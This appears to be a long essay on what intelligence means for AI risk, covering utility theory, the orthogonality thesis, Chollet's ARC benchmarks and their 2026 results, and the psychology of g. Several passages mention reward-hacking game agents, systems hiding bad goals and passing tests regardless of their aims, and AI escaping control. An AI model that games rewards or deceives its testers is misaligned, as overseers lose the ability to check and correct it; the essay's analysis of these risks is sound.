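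An agent that breaks the conditions can end up worse off than it needed to be. Someone who would swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and Bangkok for Cardiff, but would then pay to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, can repeat the cycle and lose money each time. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Aesop's fox, which jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they were probably sour. If a rabbit that can jump higher then offers to fetch them for almost nothing, and the fox refuses, the fox has either wasted energy on grapes it didn't want or missed out on grapes it did want. Its mistake was to let its failure to get the grapes change its prediction of how they would taste.

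From this theorem and others like it, they conclude that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem proves slightly less than that, because it takes the probabilities in each lottery as given and provides only the utilities. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved a result closer to what they need. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his longer list of conditions lets us work out both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. For example, someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads more likely.

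Philosophers also dispute the conditions themselves, including whether everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The economist Maurice Allais found a well-known case in which sensible people break Independence. In one version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No set of utilities fits both choices, because the first requires 0.34 · u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33 · u(2,500) + 0.01 · u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

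So a capable agent need not fit the theory exactly. But this gives little reason to hope that intelligence will determine an agent's goals, because each condition rules out some patterns of preference, so dropping one allows more.

### The orthogonality thesis

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability it gives to an outcome if it takes that action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. The world determines which probabilities are accurate, but nothing similar determines u. Suppose an engineer and a saboteur agree that a bridge has a 0.9 chance of standing if it is built of steel and a 0.2 chance if it is built of cheap iron. The engineer gives utility 1 to a standing bridge and picks steel, for 0.9 instead of 0.2. The saboteur gives utility 1 to a collapse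 and picks iron, for 0.8 instead of 0.1. More accurate forecasts would help both of them without bringing their aims any closer.

Yudkowsky and Soares sum this up as "Accuracy converges; steering does not." They think this difference makes some engineering problems much harder than others. If developers train an AI to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky, any method that works will produce a system that expects blue, grey or black, and never plaid. More data and computing power may correct its remaining mistakes without anyone having to find them, but they will not correct a system that steers skilfully towards the wrong place. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that much of the skill of steering is the same for every destination, just as an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go.

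The orthogonality thesis puts the same idea more generally. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that, in principle, an agent with "more or less" any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. Besides making paperclips, his examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

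The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent hardly counts as having a goal unless the goal is connected to its decisions, and that connection may require some processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

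In *Orthogonality*, another page that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis by imagining someone who has to make tiny titanium cubes to earn a living. She can work out how to make them efficiently, and she will keep going even if cubes bore her. Another mind could have the same reasoning connected directly to its actions, so that it makes cubes for their own sake. An AI like that could get full marks in an ethics exam and go on making cubes.

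Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website about mathematics and AI, separates a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that, for any given goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong claim is that this agent needs no special defect and pursues the goal as well as an equally capable agent would if it were well paid to do so. An agent that wants cubes, for example, would be as good at getting them as one that is well paid to make them. Both claims exclude goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and neither implies that every design can have every goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version of the thesis. He begins by showing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as impractical ideals like AIXI and as physically possible machines.

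The argument that AI is dangerous depends only on the weaker claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that skill at finding means to ends doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. This claim would still hold even if a very intelligent mind could not have some strange goals.

### Whether prediction and steering come apart

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that real minds do not have one part that predicts and another that steers. A physicist who wants better predictions has to design experiments, and if she discovers that she needs stronger magnets, she has to change her plans and get some. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering. They conclude that nobody should count on building a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

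This mixing is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the goals that come with good prediction are means to an end. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has as much reason to study magnetism as one whose goal is to understand physics, provided it can see that the knowledge will be useful later. But the mixing makes it harder to tell a lack of ability from a different goal, the problem that AIXI's "twin sister" posed for Legg and Hutter's measure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour uniquely determines both how an agent plans and what its goal is. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Observers have to add assumptions about how rational the agent is, so the theory's division into probabilities and utilities may be of little help in finding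 out a particular machine's goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims that evolved intelligence and values cannot be separated, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect animals, and perhaps intelligent aliens, to care about food and safety, but a weaker reason to expect the same of a machine whose developers choose what it learns from. The evidence from organisms would count against orthogonality if it showed that only systems with particular final goals can learn certain abilities, but it doesn't show that.

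*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a book review in Reason, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that prediction and steering are separate and Yudkowsky and Soares wrongly combine them. If intelligence includes steering by definition, the review argues, then every intelligent system is an agent that shapes the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares have assumed the danger instead of proving it. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time without clearing the traffic. The review describes language models as "prediction without steering" and the parts that turn them into agents as ordinary, understandable software.

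The objection about the definition is only partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares give the stock market as an example of a predictor without claiming that it steers. But the review is right that no definition can show that people will build powerful agents. That is a prediction about developers, and Ngo made it a separate premise. The review's description of language models has become less accurate, since the leading ones now work as agents and the trained model itself chooses most of the steps. Dung also points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that developers train commercial language models further by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that receive a reward.

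The review has a better reply to the point about experiments. A weather model that cannot run experiments may be less accurate than one that can, but it is still useful. Developers could accept worse predictions in exchange for a system that acts less. It is unclear how much accuracy they would have to give up, and companies that want the best results have a reason not to accept the loss.

Reason also argues that markets already predict and steer. They forecast shortages, move resources to where buyers value them most, and have brought great prosperity without anyone fully understanding or controlling them. This is a counterexample to the idea that anything that predicts and steers is a threat. It is less reassuring about AI, because a market's direction comes from what people want and can pay for, and a market would stop if people stopped trading. The orthogonality thesis is about machines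 whose goals need not come from human wants.

### Whether a good enough reasoner would be moral

*Moral realists* believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that humans and AI would then have a decent chance of agreeing on values, whether or not the designers had planned it. But the paper also notes that those subject to moral laws can break them, unlike physical laws. So a machine might know the moral truth and not act on it.

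To close that gap, the objection needs *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is to some degree motivated to do it. In the version that Dung takes from Häggström, the argument is that if there are moral truths, if a superintelligence can know them, and if knowing them brings motivation, then the superintelligence will be motivated to act morally. Many specialists in the foundations of ethics hold the views this argument relies on. In the 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths. About 41 per cent favoured internalism, and 45 per cent favoured the view that one can make a moral judgement without being moved by it.

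Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what to count as a moral judgement. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give good moral advice, yet feel no inclination to follow it. A strict internalist can accept that such a person could exist but deny that he makes genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Dung remarks that this is not comforting, since the internalist can say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

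A stronger kind of internalism does contradict the orthogonality thesis. It holds that understanding what is right would motivate any mind, however it was built. Its defenders then have to explain what a paperclip maximiser would fail to understand. If the maximiser predicts everything people will say about ethics and designs better factories than they can, it is hard to identify a gap in its understanding except by pointing to its behaviour. Arbital adds that refusing to call such a machine intelligent would not make it less powerful.

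Bostrom relies on a similar distinction between intelligence and full rationality. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his pleasures and pains, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning. Bostrom also finds support in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or be highly intelligent without forming those beliefs.

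In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue about reflection on goals without relying on moral realism. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life, and they ask why a machine with greater general intelligence than ours couldn't do the same. The usual reply is that it could but would have no reason to. In an example from Arbital, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to become kind because that would mean fewer paperclips.

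This reply works best for an agent with one clear and fixed final goal. People have many goals, often vague ones, and Bostrom suggests that we may let ours drift because we do not know precisely what they are. Dung answers that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. That seems too strong, since people have fasted to death for a cause. If training produces machines with many competing aims, they may well revise some of them through reflection. How they revise an aim would depend on which of their other aims they judge it by, so reflection alone does not guarantee a good result.

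This definition makes it easier to answer Müller and Cannon's objection that the word "intelligence" changes meaning during the argument for AI risk. They point out that a program with superhuman skill at Go has no information about anything beyond the board, and ask how mere skill at finding the means to a goal could threaten anyone. Skill at prediction and steering across a wide range of domains would include predicting people, including how they reflect on right and wrong. Such skill is broad enough to support the claim that AI could escape human control, and it does not require the machine to share the values it predicts.

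### Possible goals and likely goals

The most serious limit of the orthogonality thesis is that it tells us little about the machines people will actually build. It implies that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but not that it probably will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as though they had established a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Bostrom avoids this mistake in his footnote, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that every method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They expect the easy ones to be strange and unintended, but they accept that this needs a separate argument.

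The philosopher Peter Railton thinks learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Psychopaths' problems with moral thinking, for instance, seem to go along with other cognitive problems. If the connection holds for machines, very capable ones might usually turn out moral, though it would still be possible to build one that was not. Dung answers that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it. This defends the thesis but leaves open whether understanding and caring tend to develop together in practice.

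Reinforcement learning gives some evidence that a system's ability need not limit its goals. Developers can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any reward, including a video game score. Dung notes that when the score is a poor measure of what developers want, systems often find ways to collect points without playing properly, such as moving in circles endlessly. They become more skilled without their goal becoming any more sensible. But these systems are mostly narrow, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems from just any reward. If it could not, broad ability would put some limits on goals.

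Language models are a more encouraging case. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that they show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. A model that knows what people mean by "make paperclips" also knows that the request doesn't permit killing people for raw material. The paper accepts that goals may still generalise badly to some degree in unfamiliar situations, and that a system with bad goals might have a reason to hide them.

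How often training will go wrong depends on developers' methods and how well they can check the results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but gave them a taste for ice cream. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test what it had produced and make changes. Developers' ability to do these things is an advantage as long as the tests reveal what a system is steering towards. A system that understands what its testers want to see could pass the tests whatever its goal.

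## Intelligence as learning new skills efficiently

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent by the reward it collects, regardless of where its ability came from. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought the origin of the ability mattered. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

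Chollet starts from a difference between people and programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it very well must have learned it with a mind that could have learned many other things, and we can safely infer that this person is intelligent. The inference fails for a chess program if its skill comes from rules of good play that programmers wrote into it, or from more practice games than anyone could play in a lifetime. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a machine does something clever, critics decide that it wasn't really thinking. Chollet sides with the critics, because he thinks the intelligence behind a chess program is that of the researchers who made it.

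Psychologists draw a similar distinction between *crystallised* intelligence, the skills and knowledge someone already has, and *fluid* intelligence, the ability to deal with something new. In Chollet's view, AI researchers spent decades testing for crystallised intelligence even though they were hoping for fluid intelligence.

### The quantities in the definition

Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Take a single task, and let S be the shortest program that performs it to a chosen standard. The formula needs four quantities:

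- Skill, θ, is the standard of performance that the system reaches.
- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of S that the training examples leave open. Take the shortest program that does best on those examples, and ask how much more information it would take to get from there to S. If that program already does the whole job, GD is 0. If it is no help at all, GD is 1.
- Priors, P, are the share of S that the system has before it starts, whether from evolution, from programmers or from earlier training.
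- Experience, E, is the information about S that the system receives while it practises, again as a share of S.

Only relevant information counts, so a system that is learning to drive loses nothing by knowing French poetry. Repeating a lesson that the system has absorbed adds nothing to E, but a lesson it failed to absorb counts again each time. The task then contributes

θ · GD / (P + E)

to the system's intelligence. Chollet averages this over the courses of training the system might get, according to their probability, and then over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight for tasks that matter more.

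Suppose two programs learn to sort a company's invoices, and both reach 90 per cent accuracy. S is 1,000 bits long, and the training invoices do not determine 600 of those bits, so GD is 0.6. Program A starts with 100 relevant bits and gets 200 from practice, while Program B starts with 500 and gets 400 from practice.

- A: 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.8
- B: 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.6

By this measure A is three times as intelligent as B, although a manager who looked only at the sorted invoices would rate them equally. The difference should matter when the company starts receiving a kind of invoice that neither program has seen, since A has learned with less help.

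Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, for the same reason nobody can calculate Υ. The measure also requires someone to choose a range of tasks, and Chollet chooses tasks that people can learn. He does so because he regards human intelligence as specialised too, and because he wants to compare machines and people that start with similar knowledge. His measure is therefore openly centred on humans, a focus Legg and Hutter tried to avoid.

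*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. A scientist who learned slowly but now understands her field better than anyone else seems highly intelligent, yet the formula gives her a lower score for every year she studied. The formula alone is also a poor guide to danger. A machine that needed a vast amount of practice to become an expert hacker is as good at hacking as one that learned in an afternoon. Efficiency matters more in situations that nobody could have trained the machine for in advance, such as when people respond to it in ways they have never tried before.

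### Buying skill

Chollet says that experimenters can give a system any level of skill by supplying unlimited priors or unlimited data. Noughts and crosses, for example, has only 5,478 possible positions, so a programmer can store the best move for each one in a table, and the program will never lose. She has then supplied the whole solution as priors. She could instead leave the table empty and let the program fill it in from examples until it had seen every position. The program would then have no new positions to handle, so GD would be 0 and the task would add nothing to the score, however well the program played. Ned Block's machine, with its table of stored replies, would score no better.

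Real tasks have too many cases to list, but more training data can still raise a system's score on them even if its ability to learn stays the same. With each further million examples, fewer situations differ much from all those in training, so the system has less generalising to do. Skill gained this way may also be narrow. Chollet notes that winning entries on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, are often too specialised for the contest to be used on the real problem behind it.

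### Separate training and generalisation

Ngo makes a related contrast between two ways of building AI. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology for which people still had to design each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system takes on new tasks with little or no task-specific training, by reusing what it learned from other tasks.

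He expects the task-based approach to work well where data is plentiful, and thought it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first. He thinks it would struggle with a chief executive's job because each decision depends on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors and its government, and on how all of these will change over decades. Developers can't simulate that much of the world. There are also too few chief executives to learn from, and reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks. So he expects an AI that can run a company to acquire its skills elsewhere, perhaps by following instructions in a simulated world, and then adapt them. People also adapt skills they learned elsewhere, since neither evolution nor childhood gave them practice at running a company.

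Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundary between one task and the next is arbitrary. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then faced humans, who play differently. One could call that a single task or a small generalisation from one task to another. Today's leading models fall between the two ends, since their training combines text of all kinds with practice on particular kinds of problem.

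Yudkowsky and Soares describe what a system might learn that would let it generalise. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page that accompanies their book, two people move to a new town. Alice memorises the route from her house to the hardware store, then the routes to the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour or even help to plan the streets of another town. If the town had 20 places worth visiting, Alice would need to memorise 380 routes to travel from any of them to any other, which Beth can do with one map.

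A test on Alice's usual routes would therefore rank the two women in the wrong order. Yudkowsky and Soares advise asking how much something learns instead of how much it knows. They admit that there is no mature theory of generality, but in some cases one method is clearly more general than another. For example, Deep Blue's method was no use outside chess, but a variant of the method AlphaGo used to beat the best human players at Go also broke records at chess and did very well at Atari video games.

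### What the ARC puzzles ask

Chollet couldn't calculate his formula, so he designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), on which it would be hard to score well just by adding training data or built-in knowledge of the tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with yellow, or to move every object down until it hits something. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second one with every square correct.

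The puzzles' design follows the formula. Each puzzle has its own rule, so practice on the others should help only a little. Each gives only a few examples to learn from. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, only ideas that Chollet believes people have from birth or early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. This is meant to let people and machines start on roughly equal terms.

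People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a yearly contest, records that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original test's private puzzles. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two untrained members of the public had solved. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so a typical person could not necessarily solve them all.

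ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with games. The player gets no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do, what the aim is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on whether the player finishes and also on how many actions it needs, which brings the test closer to Chollet's idea of experience. As a baseline, the organisers had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

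### How the scores rose

No AI system did well on the first version until December 2024, when an early form of OpenAI's model o3 scored over 75 per cent. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 managed only 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported that the best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent by December 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026.

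Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best early score, 0.50 per cent, according to R&D World. Later in the spring, the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Less than six months after the benchmark's launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one.

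The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-setup scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5 | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
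| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

(The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79 per cent for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup in November. The 81.2 comes from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.)

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they still fit. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained.

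The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the role of the harness, the software around the model. The adapted setup contains no knowledge of the games, and people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. If the setup tripled the 7.8 per cent that ARC Prize lists for GPT-5.6, the score would still be only about 23 per cent, so most of the rise to 99.9 per cent must come from the newer model. The standard setup is still informative, because it tests whether a model can identify what will be worth remembering. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup too.

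### Better learning or more practice

These gains could mean that models have become better at working out new rules from little evidence, or that developers have trained them on so many similar puzzles that the rules are no longer very new. Such training raises P and lowers GD. It would move a model from program A's position towards program B's, and the same score would then show less intelligence.

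There is good evidence that models have had practice. Testers give them the grids as numbers, each standing for a colour. According to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, models matched the numbers to the right colours without being told how. A model that calls 3 "green" must have met ARC puzzles before, though not necessarily the scored ones or their answers, which the organisers keep private. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's particular logic.

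Skill on one version also carries over poorly to the next. In July, GPT-5.6 had solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 but could do little of ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the gap comes from the test setup, and part from the games in ARC-AGI-3, which require exploring and choosing a goal, while the grids in ARC-AGI-2 don't. But if high scores on ARC-AGI-2 had reflected a broad ability to learn anything new, we would expect higher scores on the games.

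Even hand-built knowledge can raise a score by a few points. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver with no neural network, which searches for short programs with the help of built-in pattern detectors. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the independent researcher Vakde instead kept outside help to a minimum, training a small network from scratch on ARC puzzles alone for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44 per cent on the first version of ARC and 7 per cent on the second. Vakde argues that ARC is still far from solved if we exclude language models and other systems that rely on large amounts of extra data. Excluding them is reasonable by Chollet's formula, though slightly unfair to machines,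 because people bring prior knowledge to the puzzles too.

The strongest evidence for better learning comes from ARC-AGI-3. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median leaves out everyone who gave up, which makes it harder to beat. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and now accepts that it was wrong. It found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

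Astra's notes suggest how it does this. It made up a shorthand as it went along to record where objects were and how they interacted. In a separate test that let it write programs, it began the maze game with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat, then a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. That looks much more like Beth's map than Alice's list of routes.

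Smaller systems can do some of this too. Frieder (2026) reports in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that a system running on a single graphics card without internet access scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, and keep files of what they have confirmed and ruled out. Nobody adjusts the model's weights on the test games, so it can learn about them only while playing. Frieder credits the result to many separate choices in design and training, including reinforcement learning for one entry in each contest, rather than to a single breakthrough.

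But the number of actions measures only experience within one game, while Chollet's formula divides by that experience plus whatever the model already knew that helped. Even if a model has read far more than any person could, the formula counts only the reading that shortens the solution to this particular game, and no one knows how much that is. Developers could have practised on similar games between March and September. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Astra a genuine advance but regretted how little outsiders know about how it works. For him the key question is how robust its new ability is.

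So the scores probably reflect both practice and better learning, and nobody can tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. The most informative results are the first ones on a new kind of test, before anyone can train for it. By that standard, the models of March 2026 did very badly, even allowing for a setup that made them forget. Results outside ARC are more favourable to the models. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organisers connect success in the games with the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because both take planning, memory and exploration. A mathematician produced that proof with Claude, and it was not in the training data.

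### What Chollet says now

Chollet used to be one of the best-known sceptics about language models. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because the whole industry had followed it into language models (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, 2026). According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), he said after Astra's results in September that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he now expects AGI sooner.

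He has not declared that AGI is here. ARC Prize, whose analysis of Astra he reviewed, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra a major step but points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of life. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require coming up with new ideas instead of discovering rules that someone else has set.

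The foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard after the fact, even though replacing each test as machines pass it may look like the habit McCorduck complained about. It describes the tests as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and the only way to find such a gap is to look for things that people still learn more easily than machines. If the designers look hard and find very few, that will be better evidence of general intelligence, in Chollet's sense, than a perfect score on any one test.

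## Whether any intelligence is general

The oldest evidence that people have an ability they use for many different tasks comes from school marks. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. The usual measure of such a link is the *correlation*, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise exactly in step. In his data, the correlation between French and English marks was 0.67.

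Psychologists have found the same pattern ever since. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between scores on a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. People with large vocabularies also tend to have better memories and do better on puzzles with shapes. These abilities didn't have to go together, since someone who spends years learning words has less time to practice with shapes.

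### How factor analysis finds g

Spearman supposed that each person has some amount of a single quantity, *g*, and that a score on any test combines g with something peculiar to that test:

score = λ · g + s

The number λ is the test's *loading*, its correlation with g. The specific part, s, is unrelated to g and to the specific parts of other tests. If two tests have only g in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings.

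Factor analysis calculates the loadings from the correlations. Suppose vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with shape puzzles, and arithmetic correlates at 0.42 with shape puzzles. The square of vocabulary's loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for shape puzzles. Each squared loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that g accounts for, and the average share here is about 50 per cent.

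A single general factor, g, can fit almost any three positive correlations among three tests, so checking for one takes at least four tests. Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and shapes have loadings (correlations with g) of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If g alone explains the correlations, each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings. A memory test that correlates at 0.40 with vocabulary must then have a loading of 0.5, and it should correlate at 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with shapes. Any other figures would count against a single factor.

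According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores. Much of the rest is shared within narrower groups of tests, such as verbal or spatial ones. Psychologists get much the same g whichever tests they choose. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites work in which the g from one set of tests correlated above 0.95 with the g from another. Scores on g also predict success at school and at work.

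### Rival explanations

Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Others have identified it with working memory, control of attention or the speed at which the brain processes information. On all these views, g is a real property of a person that causes their test scores. But *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) points out that a century of research has produced no agreement on what that property is.

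Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that test scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes. Suppose there are 100 processes, all independent and equally important, and each test uses 48 of them at random. Two tests will share about 23, and their scores will correlate at about 23/48, or 0.48. Psychologists find this same figure, yet no process in the example is general. Critics object that some very narrow tests also have high loadings on g, though Thomson's theory predicts this mainly for complex ones. Thomson also never identified his processes. In a newer version of the theory, Conway and Kovacs do identify them, and they give the largest role to several processes that control attention, which many different tests require.

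Van der Maas and colleagues propose instead that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who knows more words finds it easier to reason. In their model, each ability ends up at its own natural limit plus a contribution from the others. With two abilities x and y, limits K and L, and a contribution of one half each way,

x = K + 0.5y and y = L + 0.5x

A child with limits of 1 and 1 ends up with abilities of 2 and 2, while a child with limits of 3 and 1 ends up with about 4.7 and 3.3. The higher limit on the first ability raises the second ability too, so the two abilities will correlate across children even if their limits do not. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* gives some direct evidence for this. Over about a year and a half, people aged 14 to 25 with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better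 gained more vocabulary.

We cannot tell from correlations alone which explanation is right. Van der Maas and colleagues show that the simplest version of their model and the simplest version of Spearman's predict exactly the same correlations. All three explanations could be partly true.

Howard Gardner rejected general intelligence. He claimed that people have eight separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and interpersonal, and accepted that significant correlations between them would undermine their independence. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (Waterhouse, 2023) describes a study in which 200 people took tests of all eight, and most of the scores correlated with one another. Gardner replied that the tests relied too heavily on language and logic. Researchers have not agreed on standard tests for his eight intelligences, which makes his theory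 hard to refute, but most of the available evidence is against it.

### Differences between people and the abilities they share

Even if Spearman was right about the tests, g describes how people *differ*. In a population of genetically identical people with identical educations, scores would vary only by luck and factor analysis would find no g, though every one of them might be able to learn law, carpentry or physics. Chimpanzees largely lack the ability to learn such things, and people mostly have it in common.

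Van der Maas and colleagues compare two ways to interpret a factor. If several thermometers rise and fall together, the common factor is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but it doesn't cause any of them. If *g* is like the index, no part of the brain houses it, though it would still be a good summary.

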